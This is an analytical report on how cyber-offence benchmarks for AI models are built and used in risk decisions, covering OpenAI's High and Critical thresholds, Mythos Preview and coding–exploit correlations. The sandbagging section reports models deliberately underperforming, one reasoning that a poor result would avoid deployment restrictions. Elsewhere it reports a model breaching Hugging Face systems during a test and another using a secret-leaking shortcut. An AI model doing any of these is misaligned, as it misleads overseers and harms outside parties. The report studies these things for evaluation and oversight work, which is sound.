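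A harness could also overturn the ranking. Booz Allen reports that Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos when it ran in an attack harness. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* says this closed a 67-point gap, which goes further than the evidence, because Booz Allen's statement of the finding doesn't give a new index score. But if Booz Allen's finding is even roughly right, the index is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a lower-ranked model.

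The Next Web also found a contradiction in Booz Allen's results for the real flaw. Booz Allen writes that all nine frontier models it tested through their makers' services scored zero, but then writes that Anthropic's best models identified the flaw.

Booz Allen (2026) announced the index in the same press release as Vellox Labs Guile, a product that interferes with autonomous AI attackers. The company says defensive methods of this kind cut attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. According to The Next Web, nobody independent has confirmed that figure. Booz Allen also recommends binding deadlines for infrastructure operators to prove they can withstand AI attacks, which would presumably create customers for products like Guile.

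This conflict doesn't make the scores wrong. Booz Allen graded the models on network traffic and security logs rather than on their own accounts of what they did, which is a strength. Sanabria, who writes for security practitioners, likes the test's simplicity and thinks its Microsoft-based network resembles those of many companies that attackers break into. He objects that Booz Allen left out the cost of each attack, and assumes nobody was trying to stop the models. Booz Allen does call the network "defended" and mentions intrusion sensors, but recording an attack for the graders is different from having a security team shut it down.

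The 28 October update to the Booz Allen (2026) index covers 30 models, and Claude Opus 5 has taken first place. The highest intrusion score for a Chinese model has risen from 47 to 70 because of GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers without a provider monitoring its use. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack because Booz Allen lacked the special accounts that would have permitted it, so their rankings partly reflect the access Booz Allen had.

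### Security companies' share prices

Investors have sold security shares when AI companies announced competing products. On 20 February, when Anthropic released a preview of its scanning tool Claude Code Security, shares in the software company JFrog fell nearly 25%, according to CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*. CrowdStrike shares fell nearly 8% that day and about 11% on the next trading day.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, considers the sell-off an overreaction because the new tool looks for flaws in code before anyone uses it, while CrowdStrike mainly detects intruders on working systems. Barclays called the sell-off "incongruent" for much the same reason (Asianet Newsable, *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall*, 2026), and shares rebounded within days.

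Cybersecurity shares fell again on 27 March, after news of a more powerful Anthropic model leaked. ShareCompare (2026) recorded drops of 5.4% for CrowdStrike and 8.3% for Tenable by mid-afternoon. When Google launched AI Threat Defense on 27 May, CrowdStrike fell by 3.4% and Palo Alto Networks by 3%. Zscaler fell by 31% the same day, but it had just issued a poor forecast, which may also have hurt the other two.

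May was the best month ever for CrowdStrike and Palo Alto shares, which rose 64% and 57%, according to Bloomberg's *AI Fuels $280 Billion Cybersecurity Rally as Earnings Test Looms* (2026). By 30 October, CrowdStrike had gained 114% since the start of the year, compared with about 11% for the Nasdaq 100. In Asianet Newsable's *CRWD, PANW, OKTA Stocks Have Doubled This Year* (2026), analysts attribute the rally partly to fear of AI attacks. They cite IBM data showing that 85% of organisations plan to spend more on security after learning what the leading models can do, up from 64% in 2025.

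These movements don't show the effect of benchmark scores alone, since the sharpest falls followed new products and a leak. But investors seem to have changed their minds about what strong cyber models mean for security companies. In February they treated Anthropic as a competitor to these companies. By November they were buying security shares because they expected companies to spend heavily on defence against AI attacks, according to CNA's *Palo Alto's raised sales forecast powers rally in cybersecurity stocks*. The AI companies that frightened investors now also supply CrowdStrike and Palo Alto, because both are partners in Glasswing and Daybreak.

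## How the scores enter decisions about dangerous cyber capability

A risk assessor can use the same tasks as a buyer but has to run them differently, because the assessor is trying to find the most a determined attacker could do with the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testers to use the model's highest settings, the best harness available and a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone run and alter the model), testers should also retrain it, because attackers could. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone may later build a better harness.

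Judging product quality and judging dangerous capability can call for opposite ways of scoring refusals. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted a refused request as a failed task, which suits a buyer. In the biology tests described in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capability, so a model that refused every question would get the highest possible score.

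### When a 5% success rate is enough

Suppose a model produces a working exploit on 5% of its attempts. Few customers would pay for that, but an attacker could simply run it 50 times. Each attempt fails with probability 95%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 8%, which leaves a 92% chance of at least one success. For a success rate p and k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

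1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 1%, 50 attempts give about 40% and 300 attempts give 95%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because the same model makes all of them. If it lacks some necessary idea on the first attempt, it will probably lack it on the fiftieth. Suppose the 5% is an average over 100 targets. The model might have a 5% chance against each target, in which case 50 attempts at each would break about 92 of them. But the average would also be 5% if the model always succeeded against five targets and never against the other 95, and then 50 attempts at each would still break only five.

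GPT-5.6 Sol's results on SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test, show how large the error can be. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on a single attempt. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts, but it solved 68.7%. An assessor who wants to know the success rate over 50 attempts should therefore run 50 attempts, or at least avoid putting an average score into the formula.

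The dependence can also favour the attacker, who can read the log of a failed attempt and give the model a hint for the next one. Later attempts then have a better chance than the first.

The right number of attempts, k, depends on where the failures happen. Someone writing an exploit for a browser can install that browser on their own computer and fail thousands of times without anybody noticing, so only time and money limit k. Inside a company's network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm, so the single-attempt success rate matters more. A full risk assessment needs both the single-attempt success rate and the success rate over many attempts.

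### The first "High" model was a coding model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks that now limit attackers, either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. (A hardened target has strong defences.) OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

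OpenAI's CTF scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says that OpenAI will plan as though each new model could reach High cyber capability. But OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not reached that level.

A 76% score was not enough because OpenAI required good results on three tests. It had studied past cyber-attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had needed three skills: finding advanced exploits that worked in practice, automating an attack from beginning to end, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched a test to each skill, and every model before February 2026 fell short on at least one.

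| Test | Skill it stands for | How attempts count | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | Finding and exploiting flaws | At least one success in 12 attempts | About the same as its successor | About the same as its predecessor |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | Average success on a single attempt | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Whole intrusions | At least one success in 16 attempts | 53% | 80% |

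OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 as its most capable agentic coding model. It was the first model to meet all three thresholds, so OpenAI treated it as High in cyber capability, even though it was a product for programmers and had not been built for hacking.

Most of the measured progress came from Cyber Range, OpenAI's internal set of simulated networks, where the number of scenarios passed rose from eight to 12 out of 15. One success in 16 attempts was enough to pass a scenario, so a model with only a 5% chance per attempt would pass more often than not if the attempts were independent. The gain on CVE-Bench was only three percentage points, or about three runs out of 102, because OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's tasks three times each. GPT-5.2-Codex had not been rated High because it wasn't consistent enough. If its CVE-Bench score was the reason, a difference of a few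 runs determined whether a model needed the stronger safeguards.

GPT-5.3-Codex initially solved two Cyber Range scenarios by an unintended route, through a logging service that mistakenly exposed secrets. After OpenAI fixed the mistake and continued testing, the model solved one scenario as intended and failed the other, which tests whether it can avoid detection.

Outside tests by Irregular showed no clear jump in capability. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the long scenarios in CyScenarioBench. On shorter challenges, it averaged 86% in simulated network attacks and 72% in vulnerability research and exploitation. The older GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had not rated High, averaged 100% and 80% in those categories, though it ran in a different harness.

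OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, and called its decision precautionary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" on X, according to Fortune (2026). Altman's statement is stronger than the evidence, because the tests could no longer rule out the ability but did not show that the model had it.

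### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model even during development. Under the 2025 framework, the company also had to "halt further development" until it had specified those safeguards.

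On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert views and evaluations from the previous few days. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, put all agentic uses of the model under monitoring and promised to involve government agencies in testing. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

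Between February and September, the company replaced most of its evidence. It dropped the saturated CTFs and CVE-Bench, as well as an evaluation called VulnLMP. It adopted ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro and SRE-Bench from outside, and added Sandbox Bench and its own set of recent browser flaws. The six replacements test whether a model can find flaws, exploit them or understand compiled programs. None simulates a company network, as Cyber Range does, so they provide much more evidence on the first Critical condition than on the second.

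The most important new evidence came from trials that OpenAI's security experts supervised. Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. It ran in Codex with web access and up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of the job. The experts could intervene for safety and check results, but they couldn't suggest ideas or steer the research.

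After 29 hours, Astra had a working chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran code on the computer. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find flaws and use one to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

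These trials test some things that the benchmarks don't. Nobody told Astra which flaw to use or whether a usable one existed, and it couldn't have memorised a published exploit for an unknown flaw. The experts also noticed that defences were missing, which an automatic grader might not have done. But OpenAI described only two targets and withheld their names because the flaws may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't check how well defended the targets were.

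Irregular's results are more mixed. Its FrontierCyber test covers vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's trials, though Irregular may have used a stricter definition of "fully hardened" or given the model less time.

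In Irregular's shorter challenges, Astra scored 52% at avoiding detection, no better than the 53% GPT-5.3-Codex scored in February. The two models may not have faced exactly the same challenges, but there is no sign that stealth improved while exploit skill rose from High to Critical.

The published evidence doesn't fully support a literal reading of "all severity levels" and "many" critical systems. The designation still seems right to me as a decision about precautions.

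A company that waited for literal proof of dangerous capability would not add protections until its model had broken into many critical systems.

Although Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI released it on 3 September with stronger safeguards, and at first limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had also continued development after an incident in July, when one of its unreleased models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a security test. It paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, but continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical.

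It is hard to judge whether this satisfied the rule to halt, because the 2025 framework left the Critical standard to be set later. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. So OpenAI seems to have been setting the standard in the same few weeks that it was deciding whether it had met it. The precautions were expensive, though. The new monitoring, which aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

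In November OpenAI gave a second model the Critical rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. This is far more flaws than the two trials with Astra covered, but they are all in one piece of software. "Helped" leaves open how much people contributed, and the first Critical condition requires a model to work without them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to selected, vetted customers.

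OpenAI now reviews a model's safety before it moves from research to employee use and again before public release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet its standards. Reviewers can use a benchmark score to judge how much protection a model needs, but not whether that protection works.

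### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

A test can rule out a dangerous ability if any model with that ability would pass. Whether this condition holds depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability, since a capable model can fail because of a poor harness, a short time limit or a refusal.

A hypothetical example shows how much testing effort matters. Before testing, an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. In a thorough test, a model with the ability passes 95% of the time, and a model without it passes 30% of the time, perhaps because it has seen similar tasks. In a careless test, the rates are 50% and 15%. The assessor can use these rates to calculate how likely the model is to have the ability after it passes or fails each test.

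| Result | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 20% |
| Fails the thorough test | 2% |
| Fails the careless test | 13% |
| Passes the thorough test | 44% |

Failing the thorough test nearly rules out dangerous cyber capability, while failing the careless one barely changes the assessor's estimate. Passing the thorough test more than doubles that estimate but leaves it below one half, which would justify both precautions and a closer look. OpenAI's process works roughly this way. Its framework calls the automated tests "scalable evaluations" and sets a score for each that indicates a model may have reached a threshold. If a model reaches those scores, an internal Safety Advisory Group can treat it as over the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert trials or outside testing. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

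OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, says that some evaluations can help rule a threshold out, but "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". Even Cyber Range has few of the defences and distractions of a working network, so a model could do well on all three of the February tests and still fail against a company whose security team is watching.

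Low scores have also become harder to trust because a model may sandbag, meaning that it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade monitoring in those tests, so the finding doesn't show that Astra does this habitually. But Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry without being given a goal that would explain it. In some cases, the model reasoned that a poor result would help it avoid restrictions on its deployment.

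Under the Preparedness Framework, testers can respond to sandbagging by drawing out the model's full ability or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what it could have scored. Sandbagging matters less for high scores, since a model can't fake a working exploit in a well-built test. A high score can still mislead for the reasons already given, such as contamination or an unintended shortcut.

### Other companies and governments

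The 2025 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies handled cyber ability differently from OpenAI's. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set formal thresholds for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. It listed cyber operations only as an ability to investigate, and suggested that restricted access or a phased release might be suitable. Its treatment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was close to that suggestion.

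Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework did have a formal cyber level, for models that give attackers substantial help with high-impact attacks. It also set a lower "alert threshold" to give warning before a model became dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold in 2025 but not the level itself. The threshold serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's three tests did in February, but OpenAI applied the full High safeguards as soon as a model passed the tests.

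These policies are voluntary, and one company's choices can affect another's. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires them to assess cyber offence, among other risks, but lets each company define its own risk tiers. OpenAI has three tiers for cyber offence. The second and third repeat its definitions of High and Critical almost word for word, so the code has not led OpenAI to change its thresholds.

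The Preparedness Framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework, which also covers the company's duties under California law, uses a broader definition that includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A less capable model could presumably cause the smaller disaster, yet the capability tiers are almost the same. The new tiers may therefore be too lenient for the smaller harms, unless the old ones were stricter than the larger harms required.

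Governments also test models themselves. The UK set up its AI Security Institute to study models and advise, not to license them, so its influence comes mainly from its findings. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, but GPT-5.5's result came the same month as the Mythos announcement.

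One extra success in ten attempts is weak evidence of any difference, and the difference would matter even less to an attacker who can retry. If the measured success rates are right and the attempts are independent, ten tries would give GPT-5.5 an 89% chance of at least one takeover and Mythos Preview a 97% chance. Yet Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. Mythos Preview was far ahead in later exploit tests, which makes Anthropic's caution easier to defend than it would be from the institute's result alone.

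In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government was also preparing a classified process for benchmarking the most capable models, with a deadline of 1 August. Officials needed a new process because public tests were quickly becoming obsolete. David Slater of Armadin said his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "useless".

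Classified tests could use real government systems and unpublished flaws, and their answers would be less likely to leak into training data. But outsiders couldn't look for broken tasks or check how hard the testers had pushed the model. If a government announced only that a model had passed, the public would have to trust that the low score reflected the model's limits rather than broken tasks or weak testing.

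## Why coding and exploit scores rise together, and how well one predicts the other

Coding scores are public, and most launch posts include several. Exploit scores are scarcer, and companies and governments keep some of them secret. If coding scores predicted exploit scores well, an official with no access to a new model could estimate how dangerous it is from its launch post. The two kinds of score do rise together, but they would even if the skills had little in common, because newer models score higher on nearly every benchmark.

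### What fixing a flaw and finding one have in common

A programmer fixing a bug in an unfamiliar project reads the code, guesses where the fault is, runs the program to test the guess, and tries again if it was wrong. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview searched for vulnerabilities in much the same way. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe running the model in Claude Code with little more than a request to find a vulnerability. The model read the source code, guessed where vulnerabilities might be, and ran the program to check, using a debugger when needed.

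Both jobs also reward persistence. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let agents use more computing power than benchmarks usually allow. This changed both how capable the agents appeared and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. Success rates rose by up to 25%, according to The Decoder, with particularly large gains on cyber and software tasks, and newer models benefited more than older ones.

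*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed comparison by splitting vulnerability discovery into three abilities. In the first two tests, the agent must write an input that makes a real program run a particular piece of code deep inside it. In the invented file server, this might be a line that runs only when a visitor requests a compressed copy of an empty folder. To test code comprehension, the researchers give the agent the source code and a target but no way to check how close its input came. To test feedback-driven correction, they use the same 60 targets and add a tool that scores each attempt. To test path exploration, they give the agent no target and 12 hours to reach code that no earlier input has reached. The agent starts with inputs that a fuzzer collected over 72 hours, so the code that is easy to reach is already covered.

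Seven models running in Claude Code reached the target code in 19.3% of runs without feedback and 36.4% with it. Without feedback, their inputs reached the right function in 62.6% of runs, but only 30.8% of those runs also met the exact condition for reaching the target code. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is working out what the input must look like, and that finding the way through the code is easier.

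This fits what coding benchmarks reward. An agent that repairs a bug always has to find the right function, but it less often has to work out which input reaches a given line of code, because the bug report usually describes what went wrong. Vulnerability discovery therefore seems to share most of its steps with coding, and the step it shares least, working out that input, is where models fail most.

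The model rankings are less reliable than this breakdown. Each configuration had one attempt per task, so a gap of a few points is only two or three tasks. Scores also depended heavily on the harness. GLM-5.1 scored 23.3% in Claude Code and 1.7% in Terminus 2, a simpler harness. All the models came from Chinese companies, so the results don't cover the strongest models of the time. SWE-Test also doesn't test exploitation. In the 12-hour runs, five models found 13 different bugs in six programs, but they didn't have to exploit them.

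### The jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the strongest evidence that improving a model's coding skill also improves its exploit skill. Carlini and colleagues wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," and attributed them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The table compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The first two rows are from the family of repair tests that Jimenez and colleagues began.

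| Test | What counts as success | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | A patch that passes the project's tests | 80.8% | 93.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | The same, for larger changes | 53.4% | 77.8% |
| CyberGym | A crash caused by a described flaw | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz, two lowest grades | A basic crash | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| OSS-Fuzz, top grade | Full control of what the program does next | 0 | 10 |
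| ExploitGym | Unauthorised code through the assigned flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| Firefox 147 engine | A working exploit | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |

The OSS-Fuzz rows come from an internal Anthropic test on about 1,000 open-source projects that are already tested with fuzzers. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many basic crashes as Opus 4.6, and it caused ten crashes at the top grade, where Opus 4.6 had none.

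Percentages near 0 or 100 are easier to compare as odds, meaning successes divided by failures. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds rose 3.7-fold, from 4.2 (80.8/19.2) to 15.4 (93.9/6.1). They rose 3.1-fold on SWE-bench Pro, 2.5-fold on CyberGym and 12.5-fold on ExploitGym. So the ability to trigger a crash improved about as much as coding did, but the ability to write an exploit improved far more.

The gap in the Firefox result is larger still, at 181 exploits to two, but it exaggerates how many flaws the model could use. In the formal version of the test, described in Anthropic's system card, the model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, sorted into 50 categories, and gets five attempts starting from each category. It attacks the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally surrounds it. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, whichever category the model started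 from. When Anthropic removed those two bugs and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Across both versions, it could turn four different bugs into code execution, while Opus 4.6 managed one, unreliably. Comparing four bugs with one describes the increase in the range of bugs the model can exploit better than comparing 181 exploits with two. The larger ratio mostly reflects reliability, which would also matter to an attacker.

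A general improvement can produce a jump like this without any special training, because every step of an exploit must succeed. Suppose an exploit takes ten independent steps and a model completes each one 70% of the time. It then completes the whole exploit in 0.7^10, or about 3%, of attempts. If the success rate per step rises to 90%, it completes the exploit in 0.9^10, or about 35%, of attempts, which is about 12 times as often. These numbers are invented, and real steps aren't independent, but a company that tested only single steps would still see steady progress right up to the jump.

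### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Anthropic's statement is about what the company was aiming for, and the training data could still have contained exploits. Security researchers have published many detailed accounts of their work, and Mythos Preview had evidently learned from some of them, because it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs when the company asked it to exploit a set of known Linux kernel flaws. Training tasks about debugging memory errors could also teach a model much of what it needs to write exploits, and a company could reasonably classify those tasks as coding.

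The statement also credits improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy together. If most of the gain came from longer autonomous work, a benchmark of bug fixes that take a person 15 minutes would poorly predict the next jump in exploit scores. To separate the effects, Anthropic would have to train versions of the model that each lacked one of the three improvements.

One piece of evidence does support the word "general". Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into an index of capability. Its models' scores on this index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the company starts the later period. So the exploit scores jumped while scores in general were rising unusually fast. The company attributes the gain to confidential advances by human researchers. It also warns that few benchmarks were hard enough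 to measure Mythos Preview well and that a different choice of benchmarks could change the result.

The pattern also has at least one exception among Anthropic's models, since the newer Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than Opus 4.6.

### How far one number describes a model

Anthropic adapted its index from one that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had built. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a single capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The model's predicted score is

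score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope measures how quickly scores change around that point. The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Although it describes each model with only one number, it explained 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

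The formula also suggests a second explanation for the Mythos Preview jump. The odds of success equal e^(a(C − D)), so the same rise in capability C multiplies the odds by more on a benchmark with a steeper slope a. If ExploitGym's slope were about twice that of SWE-bench Verified, a single improvement in capability would explain both the 3.7-fold rise in odds on SWE-bench Verified and the 12.5-fold rise on ExploitGym. A separate exploit skill would produce the same two numbers, and comparing two models isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

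The single capability number works less well for coding than for some other skills. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for code. They also tried to predict models' time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software or research. The overall capability number explained 85% of the variation, while SWE-bench Verified scores alone gave worse predictions than guessing the average for every model. The comparison covered few models, but it is a reason to doubt that SWE-bench Verified can forecast exploit skill, since it failed to forecast performance on longer software work.

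Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that the general factor doesn't explain. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum gives every benchmark a positive weight and captures about half of the variation. The second, which is only borderline significant, is highest for models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models.

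The analysis offers two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a model that improves at one of them improves at the others too. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and companies pay to train each one. Benchmark scores look almost the same in both worlds, but Epoch AI treats the Claude factor as slight evidence for the contingent one.

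If the deep explanation is right, a company can't sell a model that is much better at programming without also making it better at writing exploits. If the contingent explanation is right, exploit skill depends on whether somebody works on it, and we can infer little about that from a coding score. SWE-Test and the Mythos Preview results support something closer to the deep explanation for these two skills in particular, because writing exploits draws on so many programming skills.

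Even a strong general factor may not measure an ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. Larger and newer models score higher on almost everything, so any two tests will seem related if the sample mixes models of different sizes or release dates.

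### Taking out the release date

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with no category for security, so applying the result to exploit scores assumes that security benchmarks follow the same pattern. Epoch also cautions that benchmarks covering many years of releases will agree more. A model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on nearly any benchmark, which raises the correlation.

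AISI found that between 2023 and 2025, the best models went from completing apprentice-level cyber tasks to completing some expert-level ones. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%. Their scores in other fields also rose over those years.

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores agree once the effect of a third variable is removed. Let x be a model's coding score, y its exploit score and z its release date. The partial correlation between coding and exploitation is

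r = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose all three correlations are 0.9. The numerator is then 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09 and the denominator is √(0.19 × 0.19) = 0.19, so the correlation after correcting for age is about 0.47. In this example, the coding score accounts for 81% of the variation in exploit scores across all models (0.9 squared), but about 22% among models of the same age (0.47 squared).

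The partial correlation is very sensitive to the correlation between coding and exploit scores. If that correlation were 0.81 and nothing else changed, the partial correlation would be zero. At 0.95 it would be 0.74. With only ten models, a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.62 to 0.98, so the data couldn't distinguish a strong partial correlation from none. Few exploit benchmarks have results for many more than ten models.

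Whether to make the correction depends on the question. An official who wants to know if next year's models will be better at exploitation can use the uncorrected correlation, because those models will also be newer. A buyer or regulator comparing two models released in the same month needs the corrected one, which implies that the model that is better at coding is only somewhat more likely to be better at exploitation.

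### Kimi K3, a strong coder with weak exploits

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a useful test because good models from other companies came out at about the same time. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that K3 scored exceptionally well on the usual benchmarks, typically matching or trailing Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecast based on those scores would have put K3's exploit skill close to that of the other two models.

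AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 on ExploitBench. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The leading US models achieved code execution on 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 on none. The Decoder reports that K3's safeguards didn't block the work, so refusals can't explain the gap. CAISI notes that its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it comes from this one benchmark.

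The result might mean that coding and exploitation are more separate than Mythos Preview's results suggest, or that the usual coding tests were too easy to show how far behind K3 was. Later results on Cognition's FrontierCode point to the second explanation. K3 scored about four-fifths as much as Claude Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 but only about two-fifths as much on the harder version 2.0. The second ratio is close to K3's ratio to the US leaders on ExploitBench. Part of the gap with Opus 5.5 comes from its later release date, but a forecaster would probably have predicted K3's exploit score better with the harder coding test.

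### Forecasts from time horizons

Time horizons compare progress in both fields in the same unit, the time a skilled human needs for a task. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed human experts on over a third of its cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length each model completes 80% of the time and how quickly that length was doubling. It also calculated an equivalent figure from METR's data on software tasks. METR (2026) publishes its own doubling times, based on a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports separate cyber estimates by Lyptus Research, which applied METR's method with ten security professionals.

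A horizon that doubles every d months grows 2^(12/d) times in a year.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, made in November 2025 | Cyber | 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, made in February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Cyber | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Cyber | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
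| AISI, from METR's data since late 2024 | Software | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| METR, since 2019 | Software | 50% | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, since 2023 | Software | 50% | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, since 2024 | Software | 50% | 89 days | 17 times |

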